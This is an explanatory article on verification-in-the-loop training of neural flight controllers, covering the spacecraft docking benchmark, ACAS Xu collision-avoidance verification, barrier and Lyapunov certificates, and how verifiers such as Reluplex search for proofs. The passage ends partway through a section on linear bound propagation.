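# Verification-in-the-loop training of neural flight controllers and what it guarantees

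## Neural flight controllers and the spacecraft docking task

Verification-in-the-loop training is a method for training neural networks to control aircraft, drones or spacecraft. During training, a formal verifier checks the network against a stated requirement, and the result is used to change the network. The verifier is a program that proves a claim for every input in a region, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. The aim is a controller that comes with a mathematical proof, for example that a spacecraft will stay below a speed limit from every starting position within ten metres of its target. The proof applies to equations that model the vehicle. It is harder to determine how much the proof assures about the vehicle itself and how useful it is to the authority that has to approve the flight.

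### What the controller does

A flight controller is the part of a vehicle's software that turns measurements into commands. The measurements make up the vehicle's state, which for a spacecraft moving in a plane is two numbers for position and two for velocity. A command sets something the vehicle can control, such as the force from each thruster. The controller reads the state and issues a command, which the vehicle holds until the next reading. The interval between readings is the time step, often a second for slow manoeuvres in orbit and far shorter for a drone. In a neural flight controller, a trained network computes the command from the state. Researchers call the mapping from states to commands a policy and write it π, so the command in state s is π(s).

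If f is the physics over one step, a controller π acting in state s leads to the next state f(s, π(s)), and applying the same expression to that state gives the one after it. The controller and the vehicle dynamics together form the closed loop. Engineers have to reason about the whole loop because a command can look harmless now and cause a crash later. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that nears an obstacle too fast to brake. The car has not crashed yet, but no available command will prevent the collision because the mistake happened several steps earlier.

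Most of these networks are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024) describe the process for spacecraft in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*. The network receives an observation of the state and picks an action, a simulator computes the next state, and a reward function scores that state. The actions are more or less random at first. The training algorithm collects many such steps and adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward per flight. Hamilton and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, and trained each network for five million simulated steps.

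Neural controllers can be useful even though classical control theory works and comes with its own proofs. One reason is computing power. Processors in space are weak compared with those on the ground, and methods that solve an optimisation problem at every step strain them. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, which describes work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, point out that their learned controllers are small and do all their learning on the ground, so running one on board takes very little computation. Some behaviour is also hard to write down as a rule but easy to score, and a network can represent strongly nonlinear responses. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, reviewed 203 application papers and found networks in all these roles, including one that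 adapted to disturbances absent from its training. They caution that the reported advantages depend on which conventional method each paper picked for comparison, and that most testing has been in simulation.

### The docking task

Much of the research on proofs uses one small problem, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions. Ravaioli and colleagues published it in 2022 in a set of aerospace benchmarks, and Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used it as a verification challenge in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. A 12 kg "deputy" spacecraft has to use its thrusters to reach a passive "chief" spacecraft. The thrusters push with at most 1 newton in either direction along each of two axes, which gives an acceleration of up to 0.083 m/s² per axis.

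The chief sits at the origin of the coordinates and travels around the Earth in a circular orbit. The x axis points away from the Earth's centre and the y axis points along the chief's direction of travel, so the axes turn once per orbit. The state is (x, y, ẋ, ẏ), where one dot marks a velocity and two dots an acceleration. The deputy moves according to the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation from 1960 that holds while the two craft are close together compared with the size of the orbit:

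ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fx/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + Fy/m

Here Fx and Fy are the thrust forces, m is the deputy's mass, and n is the chief's mean motion, the angle it covers around the Earth each second. With n = 0.001027 radians per second, one orbit takes about 102 minutes. The terms 2nẏ and −2nẋ come from the turning of the axes: a deputy that moves outward starts to drift backward, and one that moves forward starts to drift outward. The term 3n²x arises because gravity weakens and the centrifugal effect grows with distance from the Earth. It pushes the deputy further from the chief's orbit, whether the deputy is inside or outside it. The y equation has no such term, so a deputy at rest directly ahead of the chief, on the same orbit, stays there. All of these effects are tiny beside the thrust. At 150 m the 3n²x term is about 0.0005 m/s², less than a hundredth of what the thrusters can deliver on one axis.

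Docking means getting within 0.5 m of the chief. On the way, the deputy has to obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer:

√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²)

The left side is the deputy's speed in metres per second, and the root on the right is its distance from the chief in metres. At 150 m, the starting distance in the original benchmark, the limit is 0.2 + 0.002054 × 150, or about 0.508 m/s. At 5 m, where Mandal and colleagues started their training flights, it is about 0.210 m/s. The limit stays near 0.2 m/s over the last few metres, so the deputy has to approach slowly. From rest at 10 m, full thrust along one axis takes the deputy over the limit in under three seconds.

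Hobbs and colleagues explain the slowing-down rule as a way to reduce the risk from a failure close to the chief. Hamilton and colleagues relate the slope of 2n to the ellipses on which a deputy can coast around the chief without burning fuel. Under the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a deputy coasting on an ellipse centred on the chief never moves faster than 2n times its distance from the chief, so a deputy on such an ellipse always stays within the limit.

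A reward function enforces such a limit only weakly. Lu and colleagues make the general point that penalties can encourage compliance without enforcing a hard bound. In Hamilton's three-dimensional version of the task, with a 10 m docking radius, the network earns 1 point for docking, loses 1 for arriving too fast, gains a little for progress towards the chief and loses a little for fuel and time. The speeding penalty at each step is 0.01 times the excess in metres per second. Flying 0.1 m/s too fast therefore loses 0.001 per step, while the time penalty is 0.01 per step at any speed. A network that speeds in open space and brakes before the end may well outscore one that keeps to the limit throughout.

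The docking task probably doesn't need a neural network. Its equations are linear, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) starts from a classical linear controller for docking and adds a neural correction to it. The task appeals to researchers because it is small enough to prove things about, yet has a nonlinear, distance-dependent speed limit that makes the proof harder. It is still in use. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a new verification method on docking over 40 one-second steps, with a network of two hidden layers of 256 units. Hobbs and colleagues call the first docking proofs state of the art, but also say that they expose the limits of current methods, which work for systems with few inputs, few outputs and fairly simple dynamics.

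### Safety, liveness and reach-while-avoid

The docking requirement combines a safety property and a liveness property. A safety property holds if the system never reaches a bad state, which here means that the deputy never exceeds the speed limit. Formally, every state in every trajectory (the sequence of states that the closed loop passes through) must satisfy the property. A liveness property holds if the system eventually reaches a good state, which here means that the deputy docks. Formally, every infinite trajectory must contain at least one state that satisfies the property.

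A single finite run can refute the safety claim by ending above the speed limit, but it can't refute the liveness claim, because a deputy that hasn't docked after 2,000 steps might dock at step 2,001. Simulations can therefore only count dockings before some cut-off.

Each claim is also easy to satisfy on its own. A deputy that starts at rest 10 m above the chief and never fires its thrusters drifts away, staying below the limit but never docking. A deputy that ignores the limit can fly at the chief on full thrust and reach it quickly. Mandal and colleagues therefore require both at once, in what they call a reach-while-avoid task. The task has a set of starting states, a set of goal states and a set of unsafe states that overlaps neither of the others. A controller solves it if every trajectory from a starting state reaches the goal set and never enters the unsafe set. One way to prove this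 is with a certificate, a function of the state whose value falls at every step until the deputy reaches the goal set.

### What 4,000 simulated flights can settle

Before any verification, Mandal and colleagues trained networks of several sizes with PPO and tested each one in 4,000 simulated flights. Every flight began with the spacecraft at rest outside the docking region, with x and y between −10 and 10 m, and lasted at most 2,000 steps.

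| Neurons in each hidden layer | Flights that kept the speed limit | Flights that docked | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Every network except the smallest docks in at least 99% of flights. Success rates under the speed limit vary much more. They are 11%, 30%, 5%, 100% and, for the widest network, 92%. The four-neuron network keeps to the limit mostly because it makes little progress (its average of 1,821 steps seems to count each undocked flight as the full 2,000). Breaking the limit doesn't save much time. The 32-neuron network broke it in 95% of its flights and took 59 steps on average, while the two-layer network with 64 neurons per layer kept to it and took 55.

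Mandal and colleagues conclude that small networks can learn docking robustly, but that safety does not look robust even in large ones. This pattern calls for some caution because the table shows only selected results, one per network size. Reinforcement learning depends on chance, and a second training run of the 32-neuron network might have had no safety violations. Hamilton and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting, each from a different random seed. But even if chance explains the pattern, that is little reassurance to anyone who has to decide about one particular network.

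The networks that scored 100% may have failed on some flights, because the figure is rounded to a whole per cent. If all 4,000 flights were clean, standard statistics put the failure rate below roughly 1 in 1,300, with 95% confidence, for starts drawn in the same way. A small group of starting states could still lead to failure. Every test flight also began at rest, so the result doesn't cover a deputy that is already moving when the controller takes over.

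Kresse and colleagues encountered this gap with a simulated car. Their controller showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but when they computed a set guaranteed to contain every state the car could reach, this set touched the unsafe region after three steps. They note that the car may have a rare failure that sampling missed, or that the computed set, which is larger than the true one by design, may include states the car never reaches. A failed proof is therefore weaker evidence that a controller is unsafe than a crash in simulation. A successful proof is much stronger evidence of safety than any number of clean runs, because it covers all of the infinitely many states in its region.

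### Putting the verifier into training

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* that researchers typically apply formal methods only after training, to check whether the network is safe. If it is not, the engineer has a controller that usually works but no obvious next step. Retraining with a different reward might help, or it might shift the failure somewhere else.

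In verification-in-the-loop training, the network first trains until it does well on a sample of states. The verifier then attempts a proof that covers the whole region of interest. If the proof fails, the verifier's findings become part of the training signal, and the cycle repeats until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

The method has two main forms, which differ in what the verifier feeds back into training. In counterexample-guided training, the verifier returns a specific state for which the requirement fails. That state joins the training data, usually with some of its neighbours so that the network doesn't just memorise one point. Mandal and colleagues eventually used this approach to prove docking and the speed limit together, for a small network and short distances. In certified training, the verifier computes a guaranteed bound on the worst behaviour anywhere in a region, such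 as the most by which the deputy could exceed its speed limit. That bound becomes part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so every update pushes the network towards something provable, without a proof having to fail first.

Training on counterexamples can fix one failure and create another, because each counterexample is one state out of infinitely many and retraining changes the policy everywhere. Training against a bound covers the whole region, but the bound tends to be pessimistic, and the controller may lose real performance to satisfy it. With either method, the proof holds only for the exact weights that the verifier examined, so the verifier has to run again after any further training update.

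## Flight requirements written as checkable properties

A verifier can check a flight requirement only after an engineer has turned it into a mathematical statement. The weakest statements describe only the network's output. Stronger ones describe the closed loop of network and vehicle for a fixed number of steps, and the strongest cover all future time. Stronger statements come closer to what people mean by a safe flight, but they are usually harder to prove.

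### Rules about the network alone

An input-output rule requires the output to satisfy a condition Q whenever the input satisfies a condition P, which is written P(s) → Q(π(s)) for every state s. The dynamics f don't appear, so the rule is about a single decision.

Much of the early work on such rules used networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and regularly issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) notes that these advisories go to a remote pilot, so the networks do not fly the aircraft themselves. The original design looks up each advisory in a table of over 2 GB, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020)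 calls too large for older avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, which take up less than 3 MB in total, to imitate an early version of the table. Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds, and scores every advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and used it to check ten rules on these networks. Six rules held on every network tested. Another held on 41 networks, but the verifier timed out on the other four. The verifier also timed out on a rule that was tested on only one network. The remaining two rules failed. One failure was acceptable behaviour, while the other exposed an input on which a network disagreed with the table, a fault that called for retraining.

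One of the successful rules guarantees little. It covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with the aircraft at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. In that situation, "clear of conflict" must not have the best score. But at those speeds the two aircraft meet in less than a second. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 ft in that time, and a separation under 500 ft at the same altitude counts as a near mid-air collision. The aircraft will therefore nearly collide even if the network obeys the rule. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks".

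Industry has used network-only checks too. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono et al., 2021) examined two networks that Boeing had developed. One estimates the probability that an aircraft landing at an airport without a control tower will collide with another vehicle. The aircraft breaks off its approach if the estimate exceeds a threshold, set at 0.75 in the study. The network has 8 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons.

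The property was local robustness, which requires that if the network classifies an input s₀ correctly, it classifies every input within a distance ε of s₀ the same way. The team checked this for 50 simulated situations that ended safely and 50 that ended in a collision. The property held for all 50 safe situations at every ε up to 1.5. It held for 48 of the 50 collision situations at ε = 0.05 and for 45 at ε = 1.5. Some of these failures may be harmless, since a large enough change to the input can turn a collision into a miss. Each check took under a second.

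The other Boeing network, an image classifier with about 100,000 neurons, was much harder to verify. The verifier proved all 20 test images robust to the smallest perturbation, taking about 40 minutes per image on average. For a perturbation a hundred times larger, it proved none robust, found counterexamples for ten, and timed out after two hours on each of the other ten. The successful proofs covered only small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. Kouvaros and colleagues say better scalability matters most for closed-loop analysis.

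### Collisions that the network checks missed

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, put the 45 networks into a closed loop with a model of the aircraft. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory instantly and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. A failure under these conditions can't be attributed to pilot error or sensor noise.

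They worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision, computing which states could have come one second earlier, then one second before that, until they either ran out of predecessors or reached a valid starting state, with the intruder still out of range. To keep the search finite, they rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. They then replayed each collision on the original networks without rounding, and refined the grid if the collision no longer occurred.

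The search usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range but was still hit. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder approaching from behind when the networks commanded a turn back into its path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

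Random simulation can find some of these failures, but not efficiently. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with both aircraft staying at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, they found about seven in 150 million. The backward search found collisions at speeds where the simulations found none.

Bak and Tran did obtain a safety proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, fast enough to get out of the way. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs. It checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 ft/s can cross the 1,000 ft width of the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

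More recent work on compressing the table includes *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which studies a hybrid that keeps some exact table entries alongside the network. A check module returns the stored entry if there is one and otherwise runs the network. The hybrid copies the table more faithfully than the network alone, but determining whether the table itself prevents collisions still requires analyzing the closed loop.

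### Reaching and avoiding within a fixed number of steps

The next kind of property follows the vehicle for T steps. Let X₀ be the set of starting states and Xₜ the reachable set after t steps. The shape of Xₜ is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so the verifier computes an over-approximation X̂ₜ that contains it. *Closing the Loop* gives two conditions that together prove a reach-while-avoid task over the horizon:

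- X̂ₜ doesn't overlap the unsafe set at any step t from 0 to T.
- X̂ₜ lies entirely inside the goal set at some step t between 0 and T.

Both conditions work because the larger set contains the true set. If the larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true set, and if the larger set fits inside the goal, so does the true set. The unsafe set may change with time to represent moving obstacles. An engineer who only cares about safety can make the whole state space the goal, so that the second condition always holds.

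The second condition is stricter than the original task because it requires every trajectory to be in the goal at the same step, whereas the task lets them arrive at different steps. If the nearest deputies dock after 20 seconds and drift out again before the furthest arrive, the proof fails even though every deputy docked. Splitting the starting region into smaller pieces helps, because the deputies that start in each piece arrive at more similar times.

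The larger limitation is the horizon. A deputy that flies straight in from 10 m needs at least 45 seconds to dock without breaking the speed limit, so the 40-second horizon in *Closing the Loop* would end before it arrived. A longer horizon makes the computation harder, and the over-approximation tends to grow at every step. For many systems, no fixed horizon is enough. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, whose safety shouldn't depend on the length of the trip.

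### Claims about all future time

A statement about one step can be enough to prove that an infinite trajectory is safe. In the closed loop, the state that follows s is g(s) = f(s, π(s)). A set S is an invariant set if g(s) is in S whenever s is in S. A vehicle that starts in S is therefore in S after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. If S contains no unsafe state, a vehicle that starts in S is always safe.

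Julian and Kochenderfer found such a set by computation. They trained their own simplified networks, modelled on ACAS X, and divided the space of possible encounters into small cells. Starting with encounters at the edge of the system's range, they marked every cell that an encounter could enter in the next second, and repeated this until the marked set stopped changing. For the network that advises turns, the set stopped changing 115 seconds after the two aircraft had come to the same altitude. No marked cell contained a collision, and further steps could not add cells, so the result covers all future time.

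The proof rests on narrow assumptions. The two aircraft flew at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, and the proof for the original turning networks failed when the permitted turn rates were slightly looser, and also with position errors of up to 5%. In a version that advises climbs and descents, a pilot delay of three seconds made collisions reachable in the analysis, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following the previous instruction. Blocking repeated reversals restored the proof.

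Instead of listing cells, an engineer can describe an invariant set with a formula. A barrier function B gives each state a number, with the boundary of the set at zero. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(g(s)) ≤ 0.

The states with B(s) ≤ 0 form an invariant set that contains all the starts and none of the unsafe states. The whole safe region often fails the third condition because it includes states from which a crash is unavoidable, such as when the car is too close to an obstacle to brake. A useful barrier function has to exclude these states too, and finding one takes most of the effort.

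A barrier function proves only safety. A Lyapunov function V deals with arrival. It acts like a measure of energy that runs down until the vehicle reaches a target state s\*:

- V(s\*) = 0, and V(s) > 0 for every other state.
- V(g(s)) < V(s) for every state other than s\*.

These conditions force every trajectory to settle at s\* if V and the closed loop are continuous on a closed, bounded region that the vehicle cannot leave. If V instead levelled off at a positive value, the trajectory would keep returning close to states where V no longer fell, and the second condition rules out such states.

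In practice the verifier has trouble at the target itself, where V is zero before and after the step and a strict decrease is impossible. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, deal with this by allowing a small tolerance. One of their examples amounts to the condition

V(g(s)) < 0.9 V(s) + 0.000001

If this holds at every step, then after t steps V is below 0.00001 plus 0.9ᵗ times its starting value. The 0.9ᵗ term shrinks towards zero while the constant remains, so the proof shows that the vehicle ends up very close to the target, but not that it settles exactly there.

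The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the vehicle settles at the target. A Lyapunov function V gives a guaranteed part of it. Suppose the verifier has proved that V decreases from every state in a box. A vehicle starting near the edge might still leave the box on its next step, and the proof doesn't cover states outside. The usual remedy is to choose a level c such that all states with V(s) ≤ c lie inside the box. Because V decreases at each step, a vehicle that starts in this smaller set stays in it. If V is defined only on the box, the verifier also has to check that no step jumps out of the box. The guaranteed region may be much smaller than the box and smaller than the true region of attraction. A certificate for a reach-while-avoid task combines the barrier and Lyapunov ideas in a single function, and a network can learn that function along with the controller.

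Teuber and colleagues establish safety for all time in a different way. They start from a set of rules for which advisories are safe in each state. Earlier work had already used a formal logic for moving systems to prove that following these rules keeps the aircraft safe forever, so they only need to check that the network always picks an advisory allowed by the rules. This is still an input-output rule, like those of 2017, but it is far stronger because its derivation took the aircraft's motion into account.

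They applied the method to networks that advise climbs and descents, for intruders in level flight. These networks take the previous advisory into account, and they considered eight previous advisories, excluding "clear of conflict". The networks were safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend" and unsafe after the other six. In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more. The network then advised a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

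This is consistent with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for their climb-and-descend networks. Their proof covered different, smaller networks and only encounters that began at the edge of the system's range. Teuber and colleagues considered every state in which the proven rules still guaranteed a safe way out, including some that an aircraft following the network's earlier advice might never reach.

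### The docking requirement in linear pieces

Many network verifiers accept only linear or piecewise linear constraints. The docking speed limit is neither, because it has a square root on each side, one for the deputy's speed and one for its distance from the chief.

Mandal and colleagues replaced both roots with a maximum over 400 directions. The idea is that the length of an arrow equals its longest shadow. For an arrow u = (u₁, u₂), the length of its shadow along the direction at angle θ is u₁ cos θ + u₂ sin θ, which is linear in u. The shadow is longest, and equal to the arrow's full length, when the direction lines up with the arrow exactly. With 400 evenly spaced directions, one of them always comes within π/400 radians of the arrow. If m(u) is the longest of the 400 shadows, then

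m(u) ≤ √(u₁² + u₂²) ≤ m(u) / cos(π/400)

The factor 1/cos(π/400) is about 1.00003, so the two bounds differ by 0.003%, or about 6 micrometres per second at 0.2 m/s. By symmetry, the verifier can use the absolute values of u₁ and u₂, and then 101 of the directions are enough.

Mandal and colleagues had to decide which bound to use on which side of the inequality. They counted a state as unsafe if

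m(ẋ, ẏ) / cos(π/400) > 0.2 + 2n · m(x, y)

This version of the limit uses the upper bound for the speed and the lower bound for the distance, which makes the deputy appear slightly faster and closer to the chief than it really is. Every state that breaks the true limit therefore also breaks this one. A proof that the deputy never enters the enlarged unsafe region thus covers the original requirement. However, a few legal states now also count as unsafe, and a counterexample among them might be a false alarm.

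With only four directions, the longest projection of the velocity is the larger of |ẋ| and |ẏ|, so a deputy moving diagonally at 0.28 m/s would register at just under 0.2 m/s. Without the correction factor, a verifier could wrongly prove that deputy safe. With the factor, which is 1.41 for four directions, the proof would be valid but very strict. A deputy moving along one axis at a legal 0.15 m/s would count as flying at 0.21 m/s, which is too fast close to the chief. Using 400 directions makes this overestimate negligible but gives the verifier more pieces to handle.

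The region that replaces the goal, by contrast, has to lie inside it. Mandal and colleagues replaced the docking circle, which has a radius of 0.5 m, with a square of side 0.7 m. The square's corners are 0.495 m from the centre, so it fits inside the circle, and any deputy that reaches it has docked. A square drawn around the circle would have corners 0.71 m from the centre, so a deputy could satisfy the proved property while still outside the real docking region. The smaller square covers only about 62% of the circle's area, which makes the task noticeably harder for the controller. A deputy 0.45 m directly ahead of the chief has docked under the original definition but not under the new one.

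As with the unsafe set, an engineer may enlarge the set of starting states, because a proof for the larger set still covers the required states. But leaving out a difficult region of the required states leaves out part of the requirement.

### From metres to network inputs

Rescaling a network's inputs can also change what a requirement means. Engineers write requirements in metres and seconds, but networks learn best when their inputs have similar sizes, so a layer of code usually rescales each measurement first. In the Boeing study, the same ε applied to positions, headings and speeds, so its physical meaning depended on the scaling. The encoding can also cause failures. In one of Bak and Tran's collisions, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −π to π. These angles are the same direction in the sky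 but opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying problem the embedding gap. The proof about the vehicle uses physical quantities, the proof about the network uses scaled ones, and the available tools are poorly suited to proving that the two match. Engineers often write the requirement separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof about the vehicle, and trust that the three versions mean the same thing.

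Their answer is Vehicle, a language in which the engineer writes the requirement once, in physical units, together with the scaling. A compiler then produces all three versions. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide in a gusty crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 m. The network receives the current reading r and the previous reading q, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road, and the rule for the network is

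|c + 2r − q| < 1.25 whenever |r| ≤ 3.25 and |q| ≤ 3.25

The rule follows from the car's motion. If the wind and the velocity stayed the same, the car would move as far in the next step as it did in the last one, so its next position would be 2p − p′, where p is the current position and p′ the previous one. The network's correction adds c to this, and a change in the wind adds at most 1 in either direction. The network receives the readings r and q instead of p and p′, and replacing 2p − p′ with 2r − q introduces an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m from the centre, where the edge of the road is. The next reading is then within 3.25 m, so the rule applies again, and the car stays on the road forever.

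The network itself never sees metres. The scaling turns each reading r into (r + 4)/8, so the limits of ±3.25 m become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If a and b are the scaled versions of r and q, the rule becomes

2.75 < c + 16a − 8b < 5.25

An engineer would struggle to see that this formula describes a road, or to notice a wrong digit in it. Vehicle derives the formula automatically and passes it to the verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle can also turn the rule into a training loss that measures how badly the network violates it, but training on that loss doesn't guarantee that the finished network obeys the rule.

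Vehicle can't make a hard property easier to verify. The verifier it used in 2025 accepts only linear constraints, so the docking speed limit would still need its 400 directions. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extended the language to four theorem provers, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, and completed the proof about the car in each. The theorem provers accept the verifier's result through Vehicle without re-examining the network, so a mistake in Vehicle's compiler could undermine the whole proof. In two of the four, Vehicle also compares the network file with a stored fingerprint of the one it verified, so a proof can't carry over unnoticed to a retrained network.

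## How a verifier finds a proof or a counterexample

Once a requirement is written as a formula, a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the precondition P but produces an output that violates the postcondition Q. If the verifier rules out every such input, the property holds. The search also works for closed-loop properties, because an engineer can attach the equations of motion to the network and treat the combination as one larger function.

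A controller with two neurons is enough to compare the main techniques. Suppose an aircraft's altitude error e lies between −1 and 1, and the network issues the command

c = −0.5·ReLU(e) + 0.5·ReLU(−e)

ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The next altitude error is e′ = e + c, and it must stay within ±0.6. The verifier therefore looks for an e between −1 and 1 that puts e′ outside that range.

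No such e exists. If e is positive, the first neuron outputs e and the second outputs 0, so the command is −0.5e. If e is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −e, so the command is again −0.5e. The next error is 0.5e in both cases, so its true range is ±0.5. A verifier has to reach this kind of conclusion for networks with hundreds of neurons, which have too many cases to work through by hand.

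A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful, because its only failure is to stop without an answer. An unsound verifier can't supply a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that included one unsound tool, SobolBox. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if those outputs are acceptable. All 157 answers it gave on the ACAS Xu networks were correct, but the organisers penalised two of its answers on image-generating networks. Tools with a sound design can also give wrong answers because of bugs or rounding errors.

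### Why the search is hard

A ReLU neuron is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). If each neuron is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear function, and a linear program can quickly find a counterexample or rule one out. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allows 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one.

For piecewise linear networks and linear constraints, the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding one in every network would also solve a large family of hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The contest included a set of 3-SAT puzzles written as ReLU networks, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single neuron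 can handle the example clause by computing ReLU(C − A − B). Its output is 1 if C is true and A and B are false, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 otherwise. If the network outputs 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs, it reaches 1 only when every clause is satisfied. Two more neurons per variable rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Determining whether the output can reach 1 then solves the puzzle, and no known algorithm solves every such puzzle in polynomial time.

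Proving that no counterexample exists is the complement of finding one, and it is co-NP-complete. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking whether a ReLU network is a valid Lyapunov function is also co-NP-complete.

These results describe the worst case, and real networks are often much easier because most on-off patterns can never occur. In the altitude controller, for instance, the two neurons can't both be on, because e and −e can't both be positive. Yarbrough and colleagues listed every linear piece of an ACAS Xu network over its input region in eight seconds and found 39,835, far fewer than 10⁹⁰. A network with eight inputs and 512 neurons had 6.4 million pieces and took almost 16 minutes, so listing them all also becomes slow when there are many pieces.

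### Solving the constraints case by case

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier that checked the ACAS Xu rules, puts off splitting into cases for as long as it can. It treats the input and output of each neuron as separate variables and works in a loop:

1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLUs. Reluplex uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints.
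2. Look for a neuron whose output doesn't match its input. If there is none, the values are a real counterexample.
3. Correct that neuron and return to step 1.
4. If the same neuron keeps needing correction, split the problem into one case with the neuron on and one with it off.

In the altitude example, let a and b be the outputs of the two neurons, so that the next error is e′ = e − 0.5a + 0.5b. The solver looks for a case where e′ is above 0.6. It might start with e = 1, a = 0 and b = 0, which gives e′ = 1. But the first neuron should output 1 when e = 1, and changing a to 1 lowers e′ to 0.5. The solver could then raise b to 0.4 to get e′ = 0.7, but the second neuron must output 0 when e = 1.

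After several such corrections, the solver splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is on, e is at least 0 and a = e. The second neuron must then be off, so e′ = 0.5e, which is at most 0.5. If the first neuron is off, e is at most 0, a = 0 and b = −e, so e′ is again 0.5e, which is at most 0. Neither case reaches 0.6, and the same argument rules out values below −0.6, so the property holds. One split is enough for two neurons because fixing the first also determines the second. In larger networks, this kind of deduction eliminates most cases.

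Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, extends the approach to other piecewise linear functions and can divide a query among many processors. A related method, mixed-integer programming, gives each neuron an extra variable that must be 0 or 1 and passes the problem to a general-purpose solver. This can be slow. *Closing the Loop* tested two such tools on a simulated car with a 500-neuron controller over 50 steps. One took 66 minutes and the other four and a half hours, while the paper's own method took 79 seconds. Neither tool can handle smooth activation functions such as tanh, which the docking controller in the paper's tests uses.

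### Bounding the output instead

A verifier can avoid checking most of the cases by computing limits on the output. If the limits satisfy the requirement, so does every actual output.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest version. For e between −1 and 1, each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1. The command therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding e gives a next error within ±1.5. This range is valid but three times too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores how the command depends on the error. For example, it allows for a command of 0.5 at e = 1, where the actual command is −0.5.

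Linear bound propagation keeps much of that connection. Instead of bounding each quantity by two numbers, it uses two linear functions of the input. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(e) lies below the straight line that joins its two ends, 0.5e + 0.5. It lies above the line αe for any slope α from 0 to 1. This gives

αe ≤ ReLU(e) ≤ 0.5e + 0.5

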